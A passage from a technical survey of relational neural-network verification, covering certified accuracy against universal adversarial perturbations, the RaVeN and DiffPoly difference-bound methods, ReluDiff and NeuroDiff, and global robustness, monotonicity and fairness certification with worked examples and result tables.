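The first inequality holds because δ* is the worst perturbation, and the second because the linear bounds never prove a misclassified input correct. Bennett's inequality gives the third, and the last holds because the batch minimum is at most the batch value at δ*. The proof needs the random error to be small at only one perturbation, so the correction doesn't depend on the number of pixels or the size of the network.

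The team applied the theorem to a network for MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with pixel changes of up to 6/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 1,000 images, the theorem guarantees an accuracy above 84.73% on the whole distribution at 90% confidence. The correction at that size is about 3.5 percentage points, so the certified accuracy on the batch was about 88%. In the main experiments, batches of 100 images gave this network a certified accuracy of 78.7% on average. The correction for 100 images is about 11.5 points, which leaves a guarantee of about 67%. Larger batches reduce the correction and also tend to raise the certified accuracy, because one perturbation is harder to fit to many images.

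The theorem assumes random draws, so the guarantee does not cover hand-picked test images or a later change in the data. The linear bounds also make the guarantee looser, because the step from U(δ*) to V(δ*) discards every input that the network classifies correctly but the bounds cannot prove correct.

### Results on image classifiers

Zeng and colleagues compared their method with auto_LiRPA, used as a single-execution verifier, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They averaged the results over three runs with 100 random images each. Both methods use the same kind of linear bounds, so the difference between their results measures what the shared δ adds. Some of the networks had undergone adversarial training, which means they were trained on images that an attack had perturbed individually. The table gives the certified UAP accuracy in per cent for 12 of the 19 settings.

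| Data and training | Network | ε | Single-execution | Shared δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | Conv-small | 4/255 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
| MNIST, ordinary | Conv-small | 8/255 | 52.3 | 63.3 |
| MNIST, ordinary | Conv-4-layer | 6/255 | 69.0 | 78.7 |
| MNIST, ordinary | Conv-4-layer | 8/255 | 40.7 | 52.0 |
| MNIST, ordinary | Conv-big | 4/255 | 41.7 | 45.3 |
| MNIST, ordinary | Conv-big | 8/255 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
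| MNIST, adversarial | Conv-small | 32/255 | 34.7 | 44.3 |
| MNIST, adversarial | Conv-4-layer | 16/255 | 96.7 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, adversarial | Conv-4-layer | 32/255 | 54.3 | 67.0 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | ResNet-2B | 3/255 | 28.7 | 33.0 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | ResNet-4B | 1/255 | 51.0 | 54.7 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | ResNet-4B | 3/255 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The shared δ raised the certified accuracy by 0.3 to 12.7 points in 16 of the 19 settings. In the other three, neither method certified anything. The paper calls its bounds "much tighter" across all settings of ordinary MNIST training, which overstates the result for Conv-big. The gains are largest when single-execution verification certifies roughly a third to two thirds of the images. When it certifies nearly all of them, there is little room for improvement. When the bounds are very loose, a single δ can make every image's bounds negative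 at once, so sharing it no longer restricts the solver.

Conv-big, the largest MNIST network, had the lowest certified accuracy. The team suggests that its bounds may be looser, so it is not necessarily the easiest network to attack.

A comparison of defences shows that certified accuracy can be far below accuracy under attack. The team trained networks in several ways, certified them and ran three UAP attacks on them. With ε = 16/255, certified accuracy was 30.7% after per-image adversarial training, 29.0% after adversarial training on universal perturbations, and 95.7% after training that directly optimises interval bounds. None of the attacks lowered the accuracy of any of these networks by more than about 0.1 points. With ε = 80/255, only the network trained on interval bounds had a certified accuracy above zero, at 40.7%, but the network trained on universal perturbations still had 97.5%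 accuracy under the strongest attack. Low certified accuracy can therefore reflect loose bounds as much as a weak network, and training on interval bounds raises it partly by tightening them.

The absolute figures in this comparison may be unreliable. The paper reports clean accuracies of around 99% for networks it labels ResNet-4B on CIFAR-10, which is implausibly high for small adversarially trained networks on that data. Elsewhere it certifies 0% for the same architecture at only 3/255. Either the label is wrong or the training differed greatly.

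The team also tried the method on backdoor attacks by poisoning 20% of the training data with a faint trigger pattern that changed pixels by at most 5/255. Compared with the same network trained on clean data, the poisoned network's certified accuracy dropped sharply before ε reached 5/255. A conspicuous trigger with full-strength pixels caused no such drop, because its pixel changes are far larger than any ε for which the bounds are informative.

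To detect conspicuous triggers, the team used certification. They adversarially trained ten networks on the suspect dataset, fed them 100 images of random noise, and compared the certified accuracy of each class. It was noticeably high for the attacker's target class and rose with the share of poisoned data. Their explanation is that adversarial training pushes the network to rely on the trigger as an unusually dependable feature. The same pattern appeared with two other backdoor attacks, but unlike the UAP certificates, this test does not come with a proof.

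Back-substitution sets a minimum running time for the whole method, since it must run on every image before the solver can start. In 2023 the team believed the method could not yet handle networks for ImageNet, a much larger image collection.

### Bounds fixed before the relation comes in

The I/O formulation runs back-substitution on each execution separately before the LP links them. The lines that bound each ReLU depend only on that execution's own input box, and the LP receives only the resulting coefficients aᵢⱼ and constants bᵢⱼ. Banerjee and Singh attribute the method's limited gains in their later tests to this separation. The LP makes the best possible use of the bounds it receives, but it can't recover precision that the relaxation lost in a hidden layer.

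An example network from Banerjee and colleagues shows the loss. It has p = ReLU(i₁ − i₂), q = ReLU(−2i₁ + i₂) and margins 2(p − q) and 2(q − p). No single shift of up to 6 per coordinate makes the network misclassify both reference inputs, (14, 11) and (11, 14), but the LP cannot prove this.

The shift (−3, 3) moves the first input to (11, 14), where p and q are both 0, so the margin is 0. It moves the second input to (8, 17), where p = 0 and q = 1, so the margin is 2. Neither margin is negative, but the relaxation gives a negative bound on the second. In the second execution, the pre-activation z of p ranges over [−15, 9] in the input box, and the upper line of the relaxation is 9(z + 15)/24. At this shift z is −9, so the line allows p to be as high as 2.25. Even with the best lower line for q, the bound on the second margin is 2(1 − 2.25) = −2.5.

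The first execution has the same problem with q, whose pre-activation ranges over [−35, 1]. At this shift, the upper line for q allows values up to 0.75, so the bound on the first margin is at most −1.5. Both bounds are negative at (−3, 3), so t* is at most −1.5 for every choice of slopes between 0 and 1.

Because both inputs shift by the same amount, each hidden neuron's pre-activations in the two executions differ by a constant. The pre-activation of p is always 6 higher in the first execution than in the second, and that of q is always 9 lower. The linear bounds on the margins do not give the solver this information.

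## Tracking the difference between two executions at every layer

In 2024 Banerjee and colleagues presented RaVeN (Relational Verifier of Neural Networks), which links the executions at every layer, not only at their inputs. For each neuron and each pair of executions, RaVeN computes difference bounds: a lower and an upper bound on the neuron's value in one execution minus its value in the other. It then adds these bounds as constraints to the program it gives the solver.

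The method could also bound other linear combinations of values from several executions, such as sums. Banerjee and colleagues chose differences because the input conditions of common relational properties already restrict them. For example, a shared perturbation can move each of two images anywhere in its box, which changes their sum but not their difference.

### Earlier methods based on differences

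RaVeN computes the difference bounds using an abstract domain called DiffPoly. An abstract domain is a fixed format for the facts an analysis records about a program's variables, with a rule for updating those facts at each kind of assignment.

DiffPoly combines two older domains to record linear bounds on differences. The Zone domain, published in 2001 for ordinary programs, records constant bounds on the difference between two variables, l ≤ x − y ≤ u. Constant bounds don't capture how the difference depends on earlier layers. The DeepPoly domain, published in 2019 for neural networks and equivalent to CROWN, records linear lower and upper bounds on each neuron in terms of earlier neurons, but it doesn't bound differences.

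Researchers had already used difference bounds to determine how far a trained network's outputs can change when engineers compress it, for example by rounding its weights. This problem involves two networks and one input, whereas RaVeN deals with one network and several inputs. In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) set out to prove that |f′(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in a region, where f and f′ have the same layers but different weights.

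Subtracting separate ranges works badly here. If f(x) = 2.1x, f′(x) = 2x and x lies in [−1, 1], the two output ranges are [−2.1, 2.1] and [−2, 2]. Subtracting one from the other gives a difference between −4.1 and 4.1, although the true difference is never larger than 0.1. ReluDiff instead moves through both networks in step and computes the difference at each neuron from the differences in the previous layer. If a connection has weights w and w′ in the two networks and receives the values v and v′, then

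w′v′ − wv = w′(v′ − v) + (w′ − w)v.

The first term carries the earlier difference forward, and the second adds the difference caused by the changed weight.

Paulsen and colleagues tested this idea by comparing a network with an exact copy of itself. Both terms are then zero at every connection, so ReluDiff proved in less than a second that the outputs agree. They also joined the two copies into one network and gave it to two single-execution verifiers. DeepPoly could not prove the statement, and ReluVal, which splits the input region to refine its bounds, timed out after several hours. Of 842 properties of compressed networks, ReluDiff proved 745, while no other tool proved more than 413.

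When the first pass is inconclusive, ReluDiff halves the range of one input variable and analyzes each half. It chooses a variable that has a wide range and strongly affects the difference between the networks, as measured by the difference between their gradients. A variable that strongly affects both outputs may hardly affect their difference, so splitting its range would help little.

ReluDiff often has to replace linear expressions with constants at unstable ReLUs, which loses precision. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) replaces these constants with sloping linear bounds on the difference between two ReLU outputs. In the paper's example, which compares a small network with a version whose weights are rounded, analyzing the two networks separately bounds the output difference by [−21.83, 21.12]. ReluDiff narrows this to [−3.11, 2.56], and the sloping bounds narrow it to [−1.97, 1.42].

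NeuroDiff can also introduce a new variable for the difference at a hidden neuron, so that errors from that neuron partly cancel when several later neurons use it. This narrows the example's range further, to [−1.65, 1.18]. The extra variables slow the analysis, so NeuroDiff limits their number and gives priority to neurons in early layers, because errors there can grow through the most layers.

### Affine layers

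DiffPoly's rule for affine layers is simpler than ReluDiff's because both executions use the same weights. Let a neuron compute z = b + Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ in the first execution and z′ = b + Σⱼ wⱼv′ⱼ in the second. Then

z − z′ = Σⱼ wⱼ(vⱼ − v′ⱼ).

The bias b cancels, and the rule is exact. Under a shared perturbation, the differences between the inputs are constants, so the difference at every neuron in the first affine layer is also a constant and does not depend on ε. Doubling ε doubles the width of the range of z in each execution but leaves z − z′ unchanged.

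### ReLU layers

Let Δ = z − z′ be the difference before the ReLU and D = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z′) the difference after it. DiffPoly has two sets of rules for bounding D.

The first set depends on the sign of z in each execution. A neuron can be active, inactive or unstable in each, which gives nine cases.

| First execution | Second execution | D |
|---|---|---|
| active | active | z − z′ |
| inactive | inactive | 0 |
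| active | inactive | z |
| inactive | active | −z′ |
| unstable | inactive | ReLU(z) |
| inactive | unstable | −ReLU(z′) |
| unstable | active | ReLU(z) − z′ |
| active | unstable | z − ReLU(z′) |
| unstable | unstable | ReLU(z) − ReLU(z′) |

In the first four cases, D is linear and DiffPoly records it exactly. In the other five, DiffPoly replaces each remaining ReLU with one of its two enclosing lines from single-execution verification. For an upper bound on D, it uses the upper line for ReLU(z) and the lower line for ReLU(z′). For a lower bound, it does the reverse.

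The second set depends only on the sign of Δ. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, and its output never rises faster than its input. If Δ is always at least 0, then

0 ≤ D ≤ Δ.

If Δ is always at most 0, then Δ ≤ D ≤ 0. These bounds hold whatever the signs of z and z′, even when the neuron is unstable in both executions.

The remaining case is a difference that lies in [L, U] with L < 0 < U. Here D lies between min(0, Δ) and max(0, Δ). Neither of these functions is linear, so DiffPoly replaces each with the straight line through its endpoints:

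−L(Δ − U)/(U − L) ≤ D ≤ U(Δ − L)/(U − L).

The upper line rises from 0 at Δ = L to U at Δ = U, and the lower line rises from L to 0. Banerjee and colleagues show that these lines enclose the smallest convex region that contains every possible pair of Δ and D. Paulsen and Wang had already derived the same formulas for two networks with one input.

Under a shared perturbation, this case cannot occur in the first ReLU layer, where every Δ is a constant. It can occur from the second ReLU layer on. Suppose that the first layer has two neurons, p and q, whose differences lie in [0, 6] and [−9, 0], and that a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(p + q − 5). The bias of −5 cancels, so Δ lies in [−9, 6], and the formulas give

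0.6Δ − 3.6 ≤ D ≤ 0.4Δ + 3.6.

If the pre-activations in the two executions are equal, Δ is 0 and D must also be 0, but the lines allow any D from −3.6 to 3.6. Paulsen and Wang report that even small errors in difference bounds tend to grow considerably within a few layers.

### Sigmoid and Tanh

Sigmoid and Tanh are smooth S-shaped activation functions. DiffPoly bounds their differences through their slopes. Let g be the activation function, and let m and M be its smallest and largest slopes over an interval that contains the ranges of both z and z′. By the mean value theorem, g(z) − g(z′) equals Δ times the slope of g at some point between z and z′. Therefore

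mΔ ≤ g(z) − g(z′) ≤ MΔ  if Δ ≥ 0,

MΔ ≤ g(z) − g(z′) ≤ mΔ  if Δ ≤ 0.

Both functions are steepest at zero and flatten steadily on either side, so DiffPoly can find m and M in constant time. For example, if z and z′ both lie in [−1, 1], the slope of Tanh is between about 0.42 and 1, so when z exceeds z′ by 0.5, the outputs differ by about 0.21 to 0.5.

If Δ spans zero, DiffPoly again draws lines through the endpoints. The upper line runs from mL at Δ = L to MU at Δ = U, and the lower line runs from ML to mU:

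upper line: [(MU − mL)Δ − (M − m)LU]/(U − L)

lower line: [(mU − ML)Δ + (M − m)LU]/(U − L)

Setting m = 0 and M = 1 gives the ReLU formulas, since ReLU has slope 0 below zero and 1 above it. The same rule works for any differentiable activation function whose slope is easy to bound.

### Choosing bounds and substituting backwards

Several rules can apply to the same neuron, but DiffPoly keeps only one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound on each difference, to limit computation. It evaluates each candidate numerically and keeps the one that gives the tightest numerical bound.

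In the example network from the earlier sections, the neuron p has a pre-activation between −9 and 15 in the first execution and between −15 and 9 in the second. The first value is always 6 higher, so the rule based on the sign of Δ gives D ≤ 6. The rule based on the two separate executions subtracts the second execution's lower line from the first execution's upper line. The upper line reaches 15 and the lower line falls to −5.625, so this rule gives the looser bound D ≤ 20.625.

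Banerjee and colleagues use this comparison to explain why adding a subtraction rule to DeepPoly would not be enough. DeepPoly does not bound Δ at the ReLU's input, so it cannot determine the sign of Δ and must use the looser bound.

DiffPoly then tightens the numerical bounds by back-substitution. A linear bound on a difference may contain earlier differences and earlier values from either execution. DiffPoly replaces each of these terms with its own linear bound, evaluates the result and repeats the step for earlier layers. It keeps the tightest numerical bound it finds.

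### One program for all executions

RaVeN first computes a range for every neuron in each of the k executions, using an existing single-execution analysis such as DeepZ or DeepPoly. It then runs DiffPoly on each of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs of executions, using those ranges to decide whether each neuron is active, inactive or unstable. A better single-execution analysis therefore improves the difference bounds, but RaVeN keeps the ranges fixed after the first step, so the difference bounds do not improve them.

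The last step combines everything in one MILP. The I/O formulation has no variables for the hidden neurons. RaVeN's program has one for each neuron in each execution, and its constraints follow the structure of the network:

- The input variables satisfy the input condition, which for a shared perturbation fixes the difference between every pair of inputs.
- Each affine layer's variables are exact linear functions of the previous layer's variables.
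- Each activation's output satisfies the linear relaxation for its own execution, such as the triangle around an unstable ReLU.
- For each pair of executions, the difference between a neuron's two values satisfies DiffPoly's linear and numerical bounds.

The solver receives every valid bound, including those that DiffPoly discarded when it kept only one of each kind. All the constraints hold for any real set of executions that meets the input condition, so adding them can rule out false counterexamples but not actual ones.

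RaVeN encodes the output condition as the I/O formulation does, so only that condition needs integer variables.

### The example, step by step

The example again uses the network with p = ReLU(i₁ − i₂) and q = ReLU(−2i₁ + i₂). Execution 1 starts from (14, 11) and has margin 2(p − q), and execution 2 starts from (11, 14) and has margin 2(q − p). Both inputs receive the same shift (d₁, d₂) of up to 6 per coordinate, and at least one margin must stay nonnegative.

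| Quantity | Range in execution 1 | Range in execution 2 | Execution 1 minus execution 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| i₁ | [8, 20] | [5, 17] | 3 |
| i₂ | [5, 17] | [8, 20] | −3 |
| i₁ − i₂ | [−9, 15] | [−15, 9] | 6 |
| −2i₁ + i₂ | [−35, 1] | [−26, 10] | −9 |
| p | [0, 15] | [0, 9] | [0, 6] |
| q | [0, 1] | [0, 10] | [−9, 0] |

All four ReLUs are unstable. Banerjee and colleagues try to prove the property in four ways, each using more information than the last about how the executions are related.

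The first attempt bounds the two margins separately with DeepZ, a single-execution analysis that encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. Back-substitution with these lines gives

margin₁ ≥ (49d₁ − 47d₂ + 99)/36,

margin₂ ≥ (−67d₁ + 47d₂ − 484)/36.

The first bound has a minimum of −13.25, at the shift (−6, 6), and the second has a minimum of −32.44, at (6, −6). (The paper prints −31.44, which appears to be an error.) Both minimums are negative, so the attempt fails.

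The real margins at these two shifts are −2 and −18, and the ranges of p and q in the table show that neither can go lower. Better bounds on the separate executions would therefore not help, and even a complete single-execution verifier would fail to prove the property.

The second attempt, the I/O formulation, keeps the same two linear bounds but evaluates them at the same shift. The larger of the two bounds is smallest at about (−0.16, 6), where both equal −5.306. The result is much closer to zero but still negative.

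The third attempt uses RaVeN's layerwise constraints without the difference bounds, and the optimum rises to −1.564. The improvement comes from the ReLUs' lower bounds. DeepZ fixes one lower line for each ReLU before the solver starts, but the layerwise program includes both g ≥ 0 and g ≥ z for a ReLU with input z and output g, so the higher of the two applies at each shift.

The solver reaches −1.564 at the shift (−6, −1.84) by choosing hidden values that the real network cannot produce:

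| Neuron | Execution 1, real value | Execution 1, solver's value | Execution 2, real value | Execution 2, solver's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.94 |
| q | 0 | 0.78 | 2.16 | 2.16 |

With these values, both margins are −1.564, whereas the real margins at this shift are 0 and 4.32. Each of the solver's values lies inside the triangle for its ReLU, so no constraint on a single execution excludes them. The triangles can't be made smaller, because the pre-activation ranges in this example are exact.

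The fourth attempt adds the difference constraints. The pre-activation of p is always 6 higher in execution 1 than in execution 2, so p must be at least as large in execution 1. The solver's values for p, 0 in execution 1 and 2.94 in execution 2, violate this constraint.

With the difference constraints, the optimum is 0, which proves the property. The proof is short enough to check by hand. Write p₁ and q₁ for the hidden values in execution 1 and p₂ and q₂ for those in execution 2. Adding the two margins gives

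2(p₁ − q₁) + 2(q₂ − p₂) = 2(p₁ − p₂) − 2(q₁ − q₂).

The table shows that p₁ − p₂ is at least 0 and q₁ − q₂ is at most 0, so the sum of the margins is at least 0. The two margins therefore cannot both be negative for any allowed shift.

The optimum of 0 is also exact for the real network. The shift (0, 3) produces the inputs (14, 14) and (11, 17), for which p, q and the margin are all 0 in both executions, so no verifier could prove a higher value. The property holds only because the definition counts a margin of zero as correct. If a tie between the two classes counted as an error, this shift would be a universal adversarial perturbation.

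The difference constraints remove many impossible combinations of hidden values. The separate ranges of p₁ and p₂ allow any point (p₁, p₂) in a 15 by 9 rectangle, an area of 135. The constraint 0 ≤ p₁ − p₂ ≤ 6 leaves a diagonal band with an area of 54. The points the network can reach form two line segments, from (0, 0) to (6, 0) and from there to (15, 9). The smallest convex region containing these segments is a triangle with an area of 27, so the band is still twice as large as the tightest linear relaxation.

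In the first ReLU layer, difference constraints help only with neurons that are unstable in both executions. If a neuron is stable in at least one of them, the single-execution constraints and the constant difference between its pre-activations already imply the difference constraint. If few neurons in that layer are unstable, difference constraints there therefore add little, though the network's bounds are likely to be fairly tight anyway.

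### The cost of comparing every pair

For a network with n neurons, a single DiffPoly analysis takes time proportional to n³ in the worst case. It has to bound n differences, each bound may need up to n substitution steps, and each step may involve up to n terms. With k executions there are about k²/2 pairs, so the total running time is

O(k²n³) + k·C_N + C_M,

where C_N is the time for one single-execution analysis and C_M is the time that the MILP solver needs. The program has on the order of kn variables and k²n constraints.

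The solver usually takes the most time. Banerjee and colleagues timed RaVeN on batches of five images, with a five-minute limit on the solver. On a small CIFAR-10 network with 60,000 parameters, the solver took 5.0 of 8.4 seconds on average. On a larger one with 2.2 million parameters, it took 162 of 200 seconds. The solver took more than half the time on eight of the nine image and digit-string networks. On the ninth, an MNIST network with 400,000 parameters, it took 7.8 of 19.3 seconds.

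The analyses of different pairs are independent, so they could run in parallel, but the published implementation runs them in sequence. Running them in parallel would not reduce the size of the solver's program.

Large batches take a lot of computation because they contain so many pairs. Five images form 10 pairs, 20 form 190, and 100 images, the batch size that Zeng and colleagues used for the I/O formulation, form 4,950. But small batches give weak guarantees about new inputs. The formula for extending a certificate to the whole input distribution subtracts about 72 percentage points for a single batch of five at 95% confidence, so even if RaVeN certified all five images, the guaranteed accuracy on the distribution would be only about 28%.

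### How much the difference constraints contribute

RaVeN adds both layerwise constraints and difference constraints to the I/O formulation. To separate their effects, Banerjee and colleagues ran RaVeN on four networks with and without the difference constraints. The version without these constraints corresponds to the third attempt in the example.

One of the four was IBP-Small, the CIFAR-10 network with 60,000 parameters, trained to tighten its interval bounds. The test used 20 random batches of five images, with pixel changes of up to 8/255. The I/O formulation certified almost nothing at this perturbation size. Adding the layerwise constraints raised the average certified UAP accuracy to 15%, and adding the difference constraints as well raised it to 37%.

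The difference constraints also improved the results on the other three networks. Two were convolutional networks for MNIST, and the third was a fully connected network with Sigmoid activations, used to read strings of 20 binary digits under a shared perturbation. On this third network, the layerwise constraints alone did not beat the single-execution baseline or the I/O formulation. When Banerjee and colleagues added the difference constraints, RaVeN certified a smaller worst-case Hamming distance than either.

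## Properties of input pairs: global robustness, monotonicity and fairness

In the k-UAP problem, every input is a known image plus the same perturbation, so the difference between any two inputs is fixed. Other relational properties have no reference inputs. They cover every pair of inputs in a large region, often the network's entire input domain, and restrict only how the two inputs may differ. For example, a bank may require that any two loan applicants who differ only in gender receive the same decision, including applicants the bank has never seen.

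### Three properties of two executions

Each of these properties consists of an input condition Φ and an output condition Ψ for two executions. In the table, x and x′ are any two inputs in the domain Ω, which is usually a box.

| Property | Φ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| (ε, δ)-global robustness | ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε | N(x) and N(x′) differ by at most δ in a chosen output |
| Monotonicity in feature i | xᵢ ≥ x′ᵢ, and all other features agree | N(x) ≥ N(x′) |
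| Individual fairness | the protected feature differs, and all other features agree | N(x) and N(x′) give the same class |

Here δ limits the change in an output and is not a perturbation. Wang, Huang and Zhu use this definition of global robustness, with the two letters exchanged, in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022). In the notation used here, they look for the smallest δ that holds for a given ε. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues also use the definition in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), and tighten the bounds by splitting the problem into cases.

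For monotonicity, Ω can also be a small box around one test input. The property is then local, but it still involves two executions, because one predicted price is not enough to tell whether an extra room raises the price.

Khedr and Shoukry work with a more general fairness condition, which gives each feature its own tolerance tᵢ and requires |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ tᵢ. The strict version in the table sets the tolerance to zero for every unprotected feature. A looser version also lets numerical features such as age differ slightly. With two classes and margins m and m′ for the same class, linear inequalities can express the output condition as

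(m ≥ 0 or m′ ≤ 0)  and  (m ≤ 0 or m′ ≥ 0).

### Why separate ranges fail over a whole domain

In local robustness, the input box has width 2ε, so the neurons' ranges shrink as ε shrinks. But each input in global robustness may lie anywhere in the domain Ω, so each neuron's range is as wide as Ω allows, whatever the value of ε.

An example from Wang and colleagues shows the effect. Their network computes

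p = ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂),  q = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + x₂),  y = ReLU(p − q)

for inputs in [−1, 1]², and ε is 0.1. Interval arithmetic puts p, q and y in [0, 1.5]. Subtracting one execution's range from the other's gives a change in y of up to 1.5, but the true maximum is 0.2. An exact single-execution verifier hardly helps. It finds that y lies in [0, 1.25], so the bound drops only to 1.25. It would stay at 1.25 for ε = 0.001, where the true maximum is 0.002.

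Difference bounds do depend on ε. If each input coordinate changes by at most 0.1, the pre-activations of p and q each change by at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so p and q also change by at most 0.15 each. Their difference, and therefore y, changes by at most 0.3. This bound is 1.5 times the true maximum, and the factor stays the same for smaller ε.

Difference bounds work less well for these properties, however, than for a shared perturbation, which fixes every difference in the first affine layer. Under global robustness, the difference between x and x′ can be positive or negative in each coordinate, so the relaxation of the difference loses precision at the first ReLU layer. Most ReLUs are also likely to be unstable over a whole domain, so the rules based on active and inactive neurons would apply to few of them.

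### Interleaving two copies of the network

Before 2022, exact methods for global robustness used two copies of a network and linked only their inputs and outputs. The interleaving twin-network encoding (ITNE) of Wang and colleagues also links the copies at every hidden neuron, by adding one variable for the difference between the two pre-activations and one for the difference between the two ReLU outputs.

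ITNE encloses the first copy's ReLU in the usual triangle. It then encloses the relation between the two difference variables between two straight lines, rather than relaxing the second copy's ReLU separately. RaVeN later used the same lines in DiffPoly for differences that may have either sign.

The algorithm works through the network layer by layer. For each neuron, it solves an optimisation problem covering only the few layers leading up to it, to find the range of the neuron's value and the range of the difference between its values in the two executions. The problems for later layers use these ranges. The algorithm can also encode a limited number of ReLUs exactly, choosing those where the relaxation could be most wrong. The number of problems grows in proportion to the number of neurons, and each problem stays small.

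In the example, linear relaxation of two separate copies bounds the change in y to [−2.85, 1.5], which is about 10.9 times the width of the true range. With ITNE, the bound is [−0.275, 0.275], which is 1.38 times the true width.

Wang and colleagues then tested ITNE on networks that predict fuel consumption, with ε = 0.001. An exact MILP took 74 seconds for a network with 32 hidden neurons and did not finish within 24 hours for one with 64. ITNE took 5 seconds for the first and 50 seconds for the second. On the four networks with a known exact answer, ITNE's δ was 13% to 40% above the exact value.

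For MNIST networks with 1,416 to 5,824 hidden neurons and ε = 2/255, ITNE took three to five hours. No exact value of δ was available for comparison, so the team attacked images in the dataset to find pairs with a large output difference. ITNE's bounds were less than three times the largest differences found. The true δ lies between the largest difference found and the bound, so it is not known exactly how loose the bounds are on large networks.

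Wang and colleagues also used ITNE to verify a simulated cruise control. A network estimates the distance to the car ahead from a small camera image, and a controller sets the acceleration. Local robustness is of little use here because nobody knows in advance which images the camera will record, and verification is too slow to run on every frame.

The team's analysis of the controller shows that the car stays safe if the distance estimate is off by at most 0.14. Using ITNE, the team proves that pixel changes of up to 2/255 shift the estimate by at most 0.0568. The network's error on unperturbed images adds up to 0.0730, for a total of 0.1298, which is within the limit. But 0.0730 is the largest error in the team's dataset, so the safety proof assumes that no other image produces a larger one. In simulations with attacks of 10/255, about 17% of runs reached an unsafe state.

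### Proving monotonicity

Monotonicity suits difference bounds better than global robustness does, because only one feature changes, and in a known direction. In the first affine layer, the two executions differ by w(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) at a neuron with weight w on that feature, and this difference has the same sign as w. The difference after the ReLU then lies between zero and the difference before it, so the looser linear bounds for differences of unknown sign aren't needed. Such differences can first appear in the second affine layer, where positive and negative contributions mix.

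The output condition is a single linear inequality, so the verifier needs no integer variables. If DiffPoly's lower bound on N(x) − N(x′) is at least zero, the verifier has proved the property without calling a solver.

Banerjee and colleagues tested RaVeN on monotonicity, among other properties, and report notably higher precision overall than earlier methods. They say RaVeN can also verify that changing a sensitive feature leaves the output unchanged, using an encoding similar to the one for monotonicity.

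### CertiFair's fairness procedure

Khedr and Shoukry divide the input domain into partitions, one for each combination of values of the categorical features, such as occupation. They run CertiFair's verifier on the product network for each partition and report the share of partitions without a counterexample as the certified global fairness. Every partition counts equally in this share, regardless of how many real people it contains, if any.

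Khedr and Shoukry used small networks and four common fairness datasets: Adult (whether a person earns more than $50,000), German Credit (credit risk), COMPAS (the risk that a defendant reoffends) and Law School. Ordinary training produced networks that were far from fair. They then trained networks with CertiFair's bound on output differences as a penalty. The table shows the results, in percentages, for the strict property, where the two people differ only in the protected feature.

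| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with penalty | Certified fairness, ordinary training | Certified fairness, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.55 | 82.33 | 1.77 | 97.86 |
| German Credit | 75.30 | 72.66 | 14.81 | 92.59 |
| COMPAS | 68.30 | 65.08 | 47.22 | 100.00 |
| Law School | 87.60 | 84.90 | 34.16 | 70.10 |

Accuracy fell by about two to three percentage points in each case. A simpler penalty, covering only the neighbourhoods of the training examples, did better on Law School, with 86.45% certified fairness and 86.69% accuracy. Its certified fairness was lower on Adult and German Credit, and both penalties reached 100% on COMPAS.

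For the looser property on German Credit, raising the penalty weight from 0.005 to 0.01 increased certified fairness from 67% to 95% without a loss of accuracy. Raising it to 0.05 brought certified fairness to 100%, but accuracy fell to 66%.

A network that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly fair by this definition, so Khedr and Shoukry also report what share of people receive the positive class. For the looser property on Law School, this share fell from 21.5% to 9.1% and accuracy fell by almost eight points, so part of the gain in fairness came from refusing more people.

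The team also compared fairness near the training examples with fairness over the whole domain. On Adult, with a tolerance of 0.03 on features scaled to [0, 1], the verifier certified 100% local fairness but 66% global fairness. The violations therefore lay away from the training data, outside the regions that a local check covers.

Other rows of this comparison are hard to interpret because certified global fairness was 6.6% at a tolerance of 0.02 but 66% at 0.03. For one network and one set of partitions, a larger tolerance can only add violations, since every pair within 0.02 is also within 0.03. The rows must therefore come from different networks or settings, or some runs must have ended without an answer.

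A network can also satisfy the strict property and still discriminate. Deleting the protected feature from the inputs is enough to satisfy the property, because the network then receives identical inputs for two people who differ only in that feature. Khedr and Shoukry warn that deletion does not remove discrimination, because other features can reveal the protected one. For example, a network that discriminates by postcode would still satisfy the property.

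### The problem at the decision boundary

Global robustness is too strict for any useful classifier if it requires any two inputs within ε of each other to receive the same class. In a domain without gaps, only a network that gives every input the same class can meet this requirement. If we walk in a straight line from an input of class A to an input of class B, in steps no longer than ε, the class has to change at some step, and the inputs before and after that step violate the requirement.

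The argument also applies to CertiFair's looser fairness property. Within a partition, the categorical features are fixed but the numerical ones can vary, and the property allows them to differ slightly between x and x′. If they vary continuously, a partition satisfies the property only when the network assigns all its members the same class. With the penalty, every partition of Adult and COMPAS satisfied it, so those networks' decisions can't depend on numerical features such as age. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) criticise partitioning on these grounds in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*.

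The definition with ε and δ avoids the problem because it bounds the change in a score and allows the class to change. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, object that people want a classifier to give a stable class.

A bound on score differences guarantees a stable class for all inputs except those near a decision boundary, which is roughly what the definitions based on confidence require. If no score changes by more than δ when the input moves by up to ε, then no margin changes by more than 2δ, so every input whose margin exceeds 2δ keeps its class.

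### Robustness where the network is confident

Athavale and colleagues measure confidence with softmax, which converts scores z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities e^zᵢ / Σⱼ e^zⱼ. The confidence is the largest of these probabilities. For a threshold κ, their property states that

if Φ(x, x′) and conf(x) > κ, then class(x) = class(x′).

With a suitable Φ, the same formula covers both global robustness and fairness.

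To verify it, they build a product network and pass it to Marabou, a complete verifier for piecewise linear networks. Softmax isn't piecewise linear, so they replace it with an approximation built from maxima and 35 straight segments. Apart from a small error due to the segments, the approximation can be wrong by up to

(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)²

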